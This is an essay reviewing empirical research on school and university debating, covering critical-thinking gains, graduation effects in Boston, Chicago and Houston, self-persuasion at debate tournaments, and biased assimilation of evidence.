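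Kent Colbert's 1987 study of college debaters avoided this mistake by testing non-debaters too. According to Mollie Gerver's summary in an article for a university debating society, the debaters did better on critical-thinking tests both before and after their training, and their scores rose more. Their lead at the start is a selection effect. The larger gain is better evidence for debating, although students who choose to debate may also choose harder courses and read more, which would improve their scores more even without debating.

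Later researchers were not satisfied with the earlier studies. *Debate as an educational tool* (2013) describes a 1997 attempt to get scholars to cooperate on sounder studies, and still calls for more empirical work on debate and critical thinking.

### What recent studies add

The biggest recent gains in reasoning came from a critical-thinking course that involved no debating contests. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in the course with students in other philosophy courses at the same university, 397 in all. The course taught five rules, including not to infer a cause from a correlation alone and not to let money already spent affect a decision.

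Students first agreed to each rule in a case where it was obvious. For example, nearly everyone in the class could see the mistake when someone ate a chocolate bar, got acne the next day and blamed the chocolate. For the rest of the semester, they applied the same rule to cases where it was easier to miss, such as whether capital punishment works. When a student got one wrong, the teacher reminded her of the rule she had accepted.

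The course reduced four of the five biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the gains were still present 16 months later on new questions. It did not reduce the fifth, the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. Students chose their own courses, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Bishop and colleagues also checked whether the trained students had merely become more sceptical of everything, which would have raised their scores because each rule forbids drawing some conclusion.

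That check would be useful in research on debaters, who get a lot of practice at finding fault. The capital punishment exercise also differs from debating because it requires a student to apply a rule even when the result is awkward for her politics. A debater who notices that her own side's figures show only a correlation has a reason to keep quiet about it for the rest of the round.

There is still little research on debating itself. Carvalho and Queiroz e Melo (2026), in *Benefits of Student Debate in Upper Secondary Education*, searched 11 databases for peer-reviewed studies from 1999 to 2023 and found 56 that qualified. Only six were quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. Another 22 were qualitative, and eight were theoretical. The studies contained 126 references to particular benefits or drawbacks, but only five concerned critical-thinking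 skills. One of those five came from the 1999 meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues, so the review partly repeats older evidence.

Carvalho and Queiroz e Melo were looking for benefits and excluded 13 articles that did not deal with them. A study that looked for a benefit and found none could still have qualified, but they could easily have missed work on how debating might harm people's reasoning. They recorded a few drawbacks, mostly about the treatment of girls and unequal access to debating. Null results are scarce in this literature, though it's hard to know whether that is because debating reliably works or because researchers and journals are less interested when it doesn't.

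A newer quasi-experiment, *Enhancing Evidence-Based Writing and Critical Thinking Skills of High School Students* (Aarar and Pérez Valverde, 2025), tested secondary-school students who debated over Zoom. It reported gains in four of the five skills in the Watson-Glaser: inference, recognition of assumptions, interpretation and evaluation of arguments. In a questionnaire, 74% of respondents said that debating this way encouraged them to ask bold questions.

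Together with the older work, this makes it fairly likely that debate training modestly improves scores on critical-thinking tests. That would be unsurprising, since debaters practise evaluating arguments.

### Boston: debaters compared with themselves

School records offer much larger samples. In *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-Going*, Schueler and Larned (2023) followed all 3,515 Boston students who took part in the city's policy debate league at some point over ten school years. Most of the debaters were Black or Hispanic, and the typical one joined in ninth grade, at about 14. A large majority stayed only one year.

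To deal with selection, the researchers compared each debater's scores in years on the team with the same student's scores in other years. Suppose Marcus, an invented student, scores 0.30 standard deviations below average in reading in two years when he isn't on the team, and 0.15 below in a year when he is. His parents, primary school and inborn talent are the same in all three years, so they can't explain the difference of 0.15. Economists call this method student fixed effects, and averaging over all the students gave the gain of 0.13 standard deviations.

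The method can't rule out the effects of something else that changed in Marcus's life when he started debating. He might have become interested in politics that year, and then joined the team and started reading newspapers. Or a new English teacher might have improved his reading and talked him into debating.

Schueler and Larned have two replies. First, debaters' mathematics scores hardly changed, so the cause was probably not a general increase in enthusiasm for school. Second, debaters improved more on reading skills, such as finding the main idea of a passage or the evidence for a claim (0.10 standard deviations), than on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation (0.06).

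This second pattern is what one would expect if debating teaches students to analyse texts, but it is modest. In a press release, *School debate programs linked to improvements in academic achievement* (2023), Schueler described the impact as "almost entirely concentrated" in the more analytical reading skills. A gain of 0.10 would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and a gain of 0.06 to just above the 52nd. The mathematics result is the stronger answer of the two, although neither rules out the case of the boy who starts reading newspapers.

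Longer membership brought only slightly larger gains for most students. Those who debated for one year gained 0.10 standard deviations in reading while on the team, and those who debated for four years gained 0.14. A very small group who began in middle school and debated for five years gained 0.36, but students who stay that long are unusual in other ways too.

The weakest readers benefited most. Students in the bottom quarter in elementary school gained 0.24, while those at the top gained 0.10. Part of this gap could be regression to the mean, in which unusually low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would happen if the scores used to place students in the bottom group were also counted among their non-debating years. Still, the benefits were not confined to students who were already doing well.

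The 0.13 estimate may also be too low. If a student debates in ninth grade and keeps what he has learned, his tenth-grade score counts as a non-debating year but includes the benefit. But the results barely changed when the researchers left out students who had debated for more than one year, or when they left out those who had started in ninth grade.

Judged as a way to help teenagers read, the league did well. Education Next puts its cost at about $1,360 per student, roughly half that of intensive tutoring, which raises reading scores by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations.

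### Graduation in Boston and Chicago

For high school graduation, Schueler and Larned compared debaters with demographically similar students at schools that had no debate team, because students graduate only once and so can't be compared with their earlier selves. Within five years, 80% of the debaters had graduated, compared with 68% of the others. College enrolment was 53% for debaters and 41% for the others, and most of the difference came from four-year colleges.

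This comparison is weaker than the one for reading. The debaters had all volunteered for an activity that took up evenings and weekends. The comparison students had no team to join, and many of them would not have joined one, so selection may explain part of the gap.

The size of the difference in graduation, 12 points, is another reason for caution. It is hard to see how a small gain in reading, usually after a single year of debating, could have produced it. Debating may have helped students graduate in ways unrelated to reading. Tournaments often take place on college campuses, with current or former college debaters as adjudicators, and a team gives students a coach who notices when they stop turning up. These could be real benefits, but they have little to do with critical thinking.

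Researchers in Chicago found even larger differences. In a 2012 article quoted by DebateUS, Susannah Anderson and Briana Mezuk used records of more than 12,000 students and found that debaters were "3.1 times more likely to graduate". Among the students at highest risk of dropping out, 72% of debaters graduated, compared with 43% of non-debaters.

The 3.1 must be a ratio of odds, the number of students who graduate for each one who doesn't. It can't be a ratio of graduation rates, because 3.1 times even 43% is 133%. Among the highest-risk students, the odds were about 2.6 for debaters and 0.75 for the rest, a ratio of 3.4, although debaters' graduation rate was only about 1.7 times as high. As with the 44%, putting a technical measure into everyday words makes it sound much more impressive.

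The Chicago researchers dealt with selection by using school district records from before students could join a high-school team. In a 2009 study of African American boys, Mezuk adjusted for eighth-grade test scores and grades. In 2011 she and three colleagues used propensity scores with 9,145 students. A propensity score is the probability that a student will join, estimated from those records. If two girls both had a 5% chance of joining and only one did, the other girl's results are a reasonable estimate of how the debater would have done without debating. Debaters in the 2011 study finished with an average grade of 3.23 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.83 for matched students, and scored about one point higher on the ACT, a college entrance exam marked out of 36.

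A propensity score can only balance what the district recorded. The records include test results and family income, but not whether a student likes arguing or has someone to drive her to tournaments. If these affect both joining debate and graduating, matching does not remove their influence from the result.

The Chicago researchers also found that students who debated more rounds were more likely to finish school. This could happen even if debating has no effect, because a student who drops out at 16 can't debate at 17. DebateUS nonetheless treats a similar pattern in Boston as evidence that debating changes students' lives. A 2015 study by Anderson and Mezuk found that even debaters with poor competitive records were more likely to graduate than non-debaters, which suggests that being good at winning debates isn't what keeps students in school. Belonging to a team may help, or the students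 who joined may have been more likely to graduate anyway.

### Houston and the problem of mathematics

The largest study, Ko and Mezuk's *Debate Participation Increases College Readiness*, compared 1,145 debaters in Houston with 34,643 other students, using propensity scores based on eighth-grade test results and social background. The debaters' grade averages were 0.66 points higher. On the SAT, another college entrance exam, they scored 57 points higher in reading and writing and 52 points higher in mathematics, each scored from 200 to 800.

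SAT section scores have a standard deviation of very roughly 100, so these differences are about half a standard deviation, four times the reading gain in Boston. The published margins of error, about two points either way, look too small. With 1,145 debaters, one would expect something closer to six points, but the differences would still be large even with that margin.

The Houston debaters' advantage in mathematics was nearly as large as their advantage in reading, although debating involves little mathematics. This suggests that the comparison did not deal with selection. The debaters were probably more ambitious or better supported than classmates with the same eighth-grade scores. Schueler and Larned applied the same reasoning in Boston, where they took the lack of a mathematics gain as a sign that they had dealt with selection.

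Debating might instead make students work harder in every subject. A 2019 study of younger debaters in Baltimore, which DebateUS also lists, found better reading, higher mathematics scores and less chronic absence. The Boston study is the only one of these comparisons that controls for students' fixed characteristics, and it found the smallest effects. When better control for selection goes with a smaller estimate, the smaller estimate is usually more reliable, though teams in Houston and Baltimore may have done more than Boston's to keep students attached to school.

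### Reading well and believing accurately

The Boston study is the best evidence in the school records that debating improves a form of analysis. It points to a small gain in understanding difficult texts among volunteers in a policy debate league. British Parliamentary debaters, who read much less for each motion, might not get the same benefit. Schueler and Larned also say they can't predict what would happen if schools made everyone debate.

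A reading exam doesn't test whether students' beliefs are accurate. A student can correctly identify which sentence in a passage supports the author's claim, yet come away believing the claim even though it is false.

The exam also doesn't show how a student will use her skill. Suppose a policy debater reads on a card that national health insurance would cut costs by 5% if hospitals accepted lower fees. If she reads carefully, she will notice the "if". She will ask about hospital fees in cross-examination when her opponents use the card, but when it is her own, she may read it out quickly and hope that nobody asks. She understands the sentence equally well in both cases and would get full marks on an exam. Neither her reading score nor her graduation certificate records whether she thinks about the "if" when deciding what she herself believes about health insurance.

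Schueler and Larned call for better measures of critical thinking, and for research on whether debaters become better at taking other people's perspectives and telling fact from opinion. Some psychologists have studied how arguing a side changes people's attitudes, but mostly with participants other than school debaters and in exercises much shorter than a season on a school team.

Adults, at least, can be randomly assigned to debate training. In an experiment published in 2025, Lu, Zhao, Liao and Zhang randomly assigned some of the 471 participating employees of a large American company to a nine-week debate course. According to DebateUS, those who took the course were more likely to advance to leadership roles over 18 months, apparently because they had become more assertive. A second experiment with 975 people gave the same result. If the researchers had also asked everyone for probabilities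 on a list of factual questions before and after the course, they could have found out whether the new leaders were right more often or only spoke up more.

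## Do debaters come to believe the side they are assigned?

Debaters do come to believe their assigned side a little. After preparing one side of a motion for 15 minutes, they are more inclined to believe facts that suit it than debaters who spent the same time preparing the other side. The best evidence comes from the four tournaments that Schwardmann and colleagues studied in a 2022 American Economic Review paper.

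The researchers asked for probabilities on questions with known answers, so their data, unlike school records, also show how accurate the debaters' beliefs were. The beliefs were fairly inaccurate, but self-persuasion was probably not the main reason.

### What laboratory experiments had found

Psychologists have studied self-persuasion since at least 1954, when Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue in randomly assigned roles and found that their opinions moved towards what they had argued. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid one dollar to say this later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a comparison group did, while people paid 20 dollars rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that 20 dollars is a good reason to say something you don't believe,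 so you feel less pressure to start believing it.

By that reasoning, debaters should be hardly affected by their assigned side, since the draw excuses whatever they say. But being assigned a side can also change how people read the evidence. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a fictitious trial. Some pairs learned who represented whom before they read the case file, and others learned it afterwards. Everyone read the same file and had a side to win for, so any difference between the two groups had to come from reading the file with a side in mind.

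Opponents who knew their sides from the start disagreed more than those who learned them later, by 1.1 standard deviations about what would be fair and by 0.9 about what a judge would award. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment exactly in 2019, they got 0.65 and 0.39, about half the original effect.

Two of the three researchers behind the debating study had already found something similar when people talked about themselves. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), their post on the Imperfect Cognitions blog, describes how subjects took an intelligence test and then bet on their own results. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident that they had. The researchers also raised some people's confidence directly, which made them more persuasive, partly because of how they came across and not just what they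 said.

### Questions that debaters could not look up

The 2019 tournaments took place in Munich and Rotterdam. The later ones, named after Amsterdam and the London School of Economics, were held online because of the pandemic. Schwardmann and colleagues got access by sponsoring the events. 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys about 19 motions. The average participant was 21 and had been debating for more than two years, and most leaned left.

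One motion was "This House regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement". The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 Eurobarometer survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. Debaters arguing for the motion would want this to be true.

The researchers also measured confidence by asking debaters to estimate the chance that a team proposing the motion would come first in at least half of the other rooms. The question excluded the debaters' own room so that they would rate the case and not themselves. Finally, debaters divided some of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one with a stake in the motion, here a group campaigning for free movement.

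Debaters answered factual questions before they knew the motions, after their 15 minutes of preparation, and after the debate but before they heard who had won. The questions about a motion were different each time, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. In the first survey, the researchers hid these questions among decoys to avoid revealing the motions.

The Eurobarometer question is useful because debaters couldn't look up the answer or learn it while preparing, and the two sides were equally well informed on average. Debaters also knew that sides were drawn at random, so the assignment gave them no reason to trust their own side. In some laboratory studies, by contrast, participants could reasonably think that the experimenter gave them a position because it was the stronger one.

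### The gap before and after a debate

At the start of the tournaments, debaters who would later propose a motion had nearly the same beliefs about the relevant facts as those who would later oppose it. After preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart, with a margin of error from roughly 5 to 9 points. For example, if opposition speakers thought a fact that helped the proposition had a 52% chance of being true, proposition speakers put the chance at about 59%. The gap in confidence was 5.9 points, although everyone was predicting the results of debates on the same motion.

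The debaters then argued for an hour. Both sides heard the same speeches, so people who simply weighed the arguments should have moved closer together. They did take in what their opponents said, and in the online tournaments the average number of good arguments a debater could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But after the debate, the two sides were still 5.1 points apart in their factual beliefs and 7.9 points apart in their confidence.

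The rise in confidence is smaller than those numbers suggest. The researchers measured confidence after debates only at the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debates. The one-point increase could easily be due to chance, and so could the two-point narrowing of the gap in factual beliefs. If debating had halved that factual gap, the study would have had a 79% chance of detecting it. So debating probably didn't come close to bringing the two sides into agreement, though it may have moved them a little closer.

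The online debaters answered factual questions about their motions again on the second day, by which time most had argued about at least one unrelated subject. The gap was still 4.1 points, about two thirds of the roughly 6.1 points measured online after the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues put the share at 80% because they compare the 4.1 points with the 5.1-point gap across all four tournaments. The debaters had also answered these questions before the tournament, so a wish to seem consistent would have pulled their answers back towards the original ones. Nobody contacted them again after the second day, and the beliefs may have faded within a week.

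There was less evidence that debaters' values changed. The charity question had nine possible splits, and before the debate the two sides differed by only a tenth of a step, which could be chance. Afterwards they differed by a fifth of a step. In 2019, with data from only the first two tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues had reported a clearer shift in donations, but this shift did not appear before the later, online debates. They suspect that debaters rushed the question because it came last and was the most complicated. That is possible, but the shift may not have been real, since it appeared only in the first half of the data.

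Results also varied a lot between motions. For the motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average. For the motion on seizing second homes during a housing shortage, the effect was about as large as the average but in the opposite direction. A study of either motion alone would have been misleading.

### Did both sides move?

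The gap between the two sides' beliefs doesn't show which side moved. *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same data, comparing debaters' answers after preparation with their answers at the start of the tournament. Proposition speakers had moved 9.3 points towards the proposition, and opposition speakers had moved 1.5 points in the same direction. This suggests that people may persuade themselves when they argue for something but not when they argue against it.

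The adjudicators offer a useful comparison because they had no side to defend. In the online tournaments, they answered the same factual questions as the debaters just before the debates. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with whatever suits the proposition, they averaged 54.6, compared with about 50 for debaters at the start. Perhaps reading the motion moves everybody towards it. Proposition speakers averaged 60.5, which is 5.9 points above the adjudicators, and opposition speakers averaged 51.5, which is 3.1 points below. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides persuaded themselves equally, but these gaps suggest that the proposition did so more. However, the adjudicators may have started with different beliefs from the debaters.

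Brunetti and colleagues' main results held up under several other statistical methods. The gap in factual beliefs was 6.2 points after they adjusted for differences at the start. They also found that women's confidence shifted less than men's, by about 3 points compared with 7.5, but their factual beliefs shifted just as much. The difference in confidence is one positive result among several comparisons, so it needs checking with new data. The reanalysis confirms the calculations, but repeating the study at other tournaments would be a stronger test.

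### Laboratory effects and political loyalties

The gaps in belief and confidence are each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average effect across all three measures, including the charity question, is 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.87 that Schwardmann and colleagues calculated for earlier laboratory studies.

The comparison doesn't show that debaters are five times as resistant as ordinary people. The charity question pulls the debaters' average down, and without it their effect is 28% of the laboratory figure. The laboratory figure is probably too high, because researchers tend to pick topics that provoke a reaction and journals prefer striking results. If every laboratory effect halved on repetition, as the one in the fictitious trial did, the debaters' average, including the charity question, would be about two fifths of the reduced laboratory figure. The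 earlier experiment on intelligence tests found an effect of 0.31, close to the debaters' 0.26 for factual beliefs.

The researchers also compared the effect of being randomly assigned a side with the effect of politics. They classed debaters as left-leaning or right-leaning, and classed each motion the same way by which group was more inclined at the start to believe facts that favoured the proposition. The table shows the gap between proposition and opposition speakers, and the gap between debaters whose politics fitted the motion and those whose politics didn't.

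| Measure | Assigned side, before | Assigned side, after | Politics, before | Politics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (points) | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Confidence (points) | 5.9 | 7.9 (online only) | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Charity (steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Before the debates, the side that debaters had been assigned 15 minutes earlier affected their factual beliefs more than their politics did, though politics had more effect on their donations. After the debates, the differences between political groups had almost disappeared, but the differences between assigned sides remained.

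Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing for it. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so an hour of debate reinforced their assigned side but not their political views. However, the contrast between political disagreement and disagreement between assigned sides may not be very large. In factual beliefs, the political gap fell by 3.2 points and the gap between assigned sides by about 2, and neither fall is clearly more than chance. The political gap also depends on where one draws the line between left and right. When Brunetti and colleagues drew it at the median debater, the gap before the debates was 2.4 points instead of 4.6. The debaters were also mostly young and liberal, and politics would probably have mattered more in a more divided group.

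### What a distorted answer cost

In the online tournaments, the researchers tested whether debaters would give up their convenient beliefs for money. They randomly attached a prize of 5 euros to some questions and 50 euros to others. In the abstract, Schwardmann and colleagues call self-persuasion "robust to" this increase. The strength of the test depends on how much a debater lost by distorting her answer.

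Suppose a debater really believes that a statement is true with probability p but reports q, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the lottery rule that rewarded accurate answers, her chance of winning, by her own estimate, is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, so she loses the square of the distortion. If each side distorted its reports by 3.5 points, roughly half the gap, the expected loss is 0.035², or about 0.0012 of the prize. That is 6 cents of a 50-euro prize and about half a cent of a 5-euro prize. The researchers paid out on only one randomly chosen 50-euro question per person, from about 17, so the expected loss on any single answer was a third of a cent.

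Raising the prize from half a cent to 6 cents adds little incentive. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the smaller prize and 8.1 with the larger one, and the gap in confidence was 9.0 and 5.0 points. Neither gap differed significantly between the two prizes, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the larger prize cut self-persuasion by half on either measure.

The experiment doesn't show that debaters keep their distorted beliefs when doing so costs them more than a trivial amount of money. A shift of 3.5 points would cost 5 euros only if the prize were about 4,000 euros. A prize that large might make debaters drop a belief they hold because it is convenient and loses them little money, but it wouldn't change their answers if they don't notice that their beliefs have moved.

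The cost also depends on how the shift is spread among debaters. An average shift of 3.5 points could mean a slight bias in everyone or a serious one in a few. If one debater in ten moved by 35 points and the rest didn't move at all, that debater would lose about 6 euros of a 50-euro prize, and the average loss across all debaters would be 61 cents.

### Less accurate than a constant 50%

Schwardmann and colleagues also estimated the cost by comparing debaters with adjudicators. Adjudicators' answers gave them a 69.3% chance of the prize on average, while debaters' answers gave them a 65.6% chance with the small prize and 65.3% with the large one. On a 50-euro prize, the difference is worth 2 euros, more than 30 times the earlier figure of 6 cents.

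Large shifts in belief by a minority of debaters may account for some of the 2 euros. But adjudicators also tend to be more experienced than debaters and may simply have known more of the answers.

Both the debaters and the adjudicators did worse than someone who answered "50%" to every question, who would have had a 75% chance. The debaters' answers were about as accurate as those of a person who always says she is 80% sure and is right half the time. Since the adjudicators also fell nearly 6 percentage points short of 75%, self-persuasion can account for at most 4 points of the debaters' roughly 10-point shortfall, and some of those 4 may reflect a difference in knowledge. Most of the shortfall came from debaters being much too sure about policy facts.

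That doesn't mean debating made them overconfident, because people are often too sure of themselves on factual quizzes and no group of non-debaters took this one. The online tournaments also had only 30 factual questions, so a few with surprising answers could have lowered everyone's score.

### Adjudicators saw it coming

The researchers paid the online adjudicators to predict each side's answers. The adjudicators expected the two sides' factual beliefs to differ by 10.5 points, and the actual gap in those tournaments was 7.8. They expected a gap of 7.7 points in confidence, and the actual gap was 7.2. They also had some idea which motions would produce larger gaps, though there were only ten motions to predict.

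The adjudicators correctly predicted the direction and rough size of the bias, though being asked to predict each side's answers separately may have hinted that the answers would differ. Their predictions fit with the rule of thumb at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) that speakers can't reliably judge their own debates. Since many adjudicators are debaters themselves, debaters apparently know about self-persuasion, at least in other people, but it still happens to them.

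### Do experienced debaters resist it?

If debating trained people to separate what they argue from what they think, experienced debaters should persuade themselves less than beginners. Their factual beliefs fit this pattern, but their confidence did not. After preparation, the two sides' factual beliefs were 10.0 points apart among debaters with less than the median experience and 4.1 points apart among those with more, a difference too large to put down to chance. The gap in confidence was 5.8 points among the less experienced and 6.2 among the more experienced.

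Debaters who had been more successful at past tournaments showed the same pattern. Their gap in factual beliefs was 4.2 points, compared with 9.6 for the less successful. This is only partly independent evidence, because many of the successful debaters were also the experienced ones.

Practice is one explanation. Someone who has defended 200 positions, about half of them against her inclinations, may have learned that a fact is no more likely to be true because it helps her case. But the researchers compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they gained experience. Debaters who are easily persuaded by their own case may enjoy debating less, or lose more often, and quit. The veterans would then be people who had always been less easily persuaded.

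Experienced debaters may also just know more. A debater who has read about British attitudes to Europe can better guess what the Eurobarometer survey found, so 15 minutes of wanting a particular answer will move her estimate less. Her reading won't help her predict which side will win the debate in the next room. This would explain why experience goes with a smaller shift in factual beliefs but not in confidence. Practice at detachment should have reduced both shifts, since experienced debaters know that the people who write the motions try to make them balanced.

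To separate these explanations, someone would have to test the same debaters every year, including those who quit, and measure how much they know about each topic. For now, the result is mildly encouraging for defenders of debating, because it at least makes it unlikely that years of practice greatly increase self-persuasion about facts. But people with years of practice were no better at judging the strength of their own case than people with a few months.

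### Lopsided preparation

The most obvious cause of self-persuasion is that debaters spend their preparation time looking for reasons on one side. After the 15 minutes of preparation, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how many good arguments they had thought of for and against the motion. On average, debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The difference was half an argument among those they considered very strong.

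Debaters can reasonably have more arguments for their own side, since their task is to find them. But when asked for a probability, they make a mistake if they forget that they went looking for those arguments, just as someone who spent all morning searching a beach for green glass would be wrong to conclude from her full bucket that most glass is green.

A passage on self-persuasion in *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, suggests why people might fail to correct for this. People are less critical of information they come up with themselves than of information from outside. They also tend to think of the reasons they find most convincing, so each speech tends to contain the arguments most likely to persuade its writer.

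The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else, such as enthusiasm for the side, affected both the number of arguments and the beliefs. Still, the low figure for facts makes sense, because two extra arguments against free movement are very little evidence about a survey result. And among debaters on the same side, those with a more lopsided list were hardly more likely to believe the convenient facts.

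Something else must therefore account for most of the shift in factual beliefs. A debater might remember facts selectively or want the convenient ones to be true. The number of arguments is also a crude measure, because one vivid example can persuade her more than three dull points. We can't tell from the study which of these matters most.

### Is it self-deception?

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, because someone who believes what she is saying has no doubts to hide and is less likely to give herself away. If that is right, debaters who believe their side should do better.

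There is some weak evidence that they do. Debaters whose factual beliefs or confidence favoured their side got slightly higher speaker scores. Beliefs from before the tournament showed the same pattern. That result is more interesting because the draw decided whether those beliefs fit a debater's side. But the effects are very small and fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Brunetti and colleagues could not recheck them because the original researchers had not released the speaker scores, which would have identified individual debaters.

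Even if the effect is real, sincerity may not be the cause. A debater who thinks immigration raised wages already has an argument if she is assigned to defend free movement, but that belief works against her if she has to oppose it. She would score better defending it even if adjudicators read a transcript and couldn't hear how sincere she sounded. Researchers have since asked whether AI models also argue better for answers they hold to be true.

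Self-deception also implies more than a change of mind. Under the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief, despite evidence against it, because of some motive or emotion. She may also behave in ways that suggest she partly knows the truth. A debater who is persuaded merely because she has learned many arguments for one side doesn't fit this definition. She has made an error in weighing evidence, and might have made the same error after being given a one-sided reading list.

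Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, tested this distinction with an experiment. They paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and others to summarise arguments on one side of it. Both groups worked with one-sided material, but only the persuaders had anything to gain from believing it. If people deceive themselves to become more persuasive, the persuaders' beliefs should shift further than the summarisers' do. If the shifts are about the same size, the material is enough to explain them.

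Zhang and Rand's finished paper, which Rand lists among his 2025 articles in *Cognition*, is titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. They conclude that a shift in beliefs does not by itself show that persuaders have deceived themselves, though some may have. Their participants wrote messages about a social issue and, unlike debaters, didn't have to face an opponent or adjudicators within minutes.

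Why debaters' beliefs shift matters quite a lot to whether debating makes them sophists. If the cause is that they have only looked at one side, making them prepare both should mostly fix it. But if their beliefs shift because they want to win, preparing both sides may just give them more practice at explaining away objections. The tournament data are consistent with a mixture of the two causes, with one-sided preparation affecting debaters' confidence more than their factual beliefs.

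### An hour on one side, or a career

*Polarized Speech* (Kish, 2022), Carnegie Mellon University's report on the study, quotes Schwardmann as saying that the study offers "a window into politics" and into how a politician's beliefs may evolve. The American Economic Association suggests that the findings may help explain why political discussion can polarise people.

Debaters may come to believe the side they are assigned, but they switch sides far more often than politicians do. A politician usually argues for the same party for decades, while a British Parliamentary debater gets a new motion and a new side every couple of hours and may well have to defend the opposite politics next time. If each round leaves her a few points too sure of some convenient fact, and if that lasts, she will collect many small errors, but they will point in random directions and so won't make her steadily more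 left-wing or right-wing. These experiments did not test for the different bias that Ellis and Hovagimian feared, a habit of defending one's own convictions at all costs.

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply where people are trying to reach agreement. The findings also may not carry over to policy debate, where a student might spend a year arguing both for and against national health insurance. She has to prepare each side in turn, and her second round could undo some of the first round's effect on her beliefs.

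## Does arguing against your own view open your mind?

A pull towards the assigned side might be useful for a debater who already has an opinion. Suppose a student favours rent control and has mostly read people who agree with her, so she knows six good arguments for it and one against. If she is then assigned to oppose it, she has to work out that landlords might sell up, builders might stay away, and tenants might turn down better jobs to keep a cheap flat. Telling her to keep an open mind would not have given her these arguments.

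The strongest proposed explanation of how switch-side debating could open minds is that building the opposing case gives people reasons they would not otherwise have looked for. This should improve their judgement if their original opinion was lopsided because of where they had looked for reasons, and if they give the new ones fair weight. Psychologists have good evidence that people often don't weigh new reasons fairly.

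### How people read evidence they dislike

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, described the problem of biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that supports their opinion at face value but examine contrary evidence critically.

According to Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the experiment, the original researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half for it and half against. Each student read the result of an invented study on whether the death penalty deters murder, followed by its methods and some criticisms. The student rated the study's quality on a scale from −8 to 8, then did the same for a second invented study with the opposite result. The researchers varied which research method went with which result, so the better design did not always support the same side.

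Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on average and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more hostile. Moving further in the direction one already leaned is called attitude polarisation.

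The finding about ratings has held up well. Among 118 people whom Guess and Coppock tested online in 2014, each side again rated the study it agreed with about three points higher than the other. Polarisation appears when researchers ask people how much their opinions have changed, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after people saw the evidence has found it. When they randomly gave people different mixtures of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also concluded that genuine polarisation is infrequent, and that some apparent polarisation came from people with no opinion forming a moderate one.

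People judge studies they dislike more harshly, but they usually still learn something from them. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. Debaters practise finding ways to refute the other team's speeches, so debating could make them better at dismissing whatever they don't want to hear.

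It is sometimes reasonable, though, to mark down a study because its conclusion contradicts your view. A doctor who reads a study concluding that cigarettes are harmless should suspect an error in it, because she has very good reasons to think smoking is harmful.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) looked for a way to reduce bias. In one experiment, participants again judged conflicting evidence on a social issue. The researchers told some of them to ask at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had found the opposite, and told others only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In a second experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality. People doing this tend to choose questions that invite a confirming answer. For example, to find out whether a stranger is outgoing, they might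 ask what she does to liven up a party.

Considering the opposite reduced the bias in both experiments, and it worked better than the plea for fairness, which is of little use to people who already believe they are being fair. According to *Debate as an educational tool*, a direct instruction to consider the opposite helped, and so did materials that just made the opposing possibility more noticeable. This suggests that much of the bias comes from not thinking of the alternative.

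The remedy resembles switch-side debating, but the participants in 1984 had nothing to win, and the instruction made them apply one standard to both kinds of result. A debater assigned the opposite side has a reason to judge evidence for that side leniently and all other evidence harshly, so she may only reverse her old bias. Policy debate comes closer to the remedy because a debater may rely on a study in one round and attack it in the next. Having applied both standards to the same study, she might notice that they differ.

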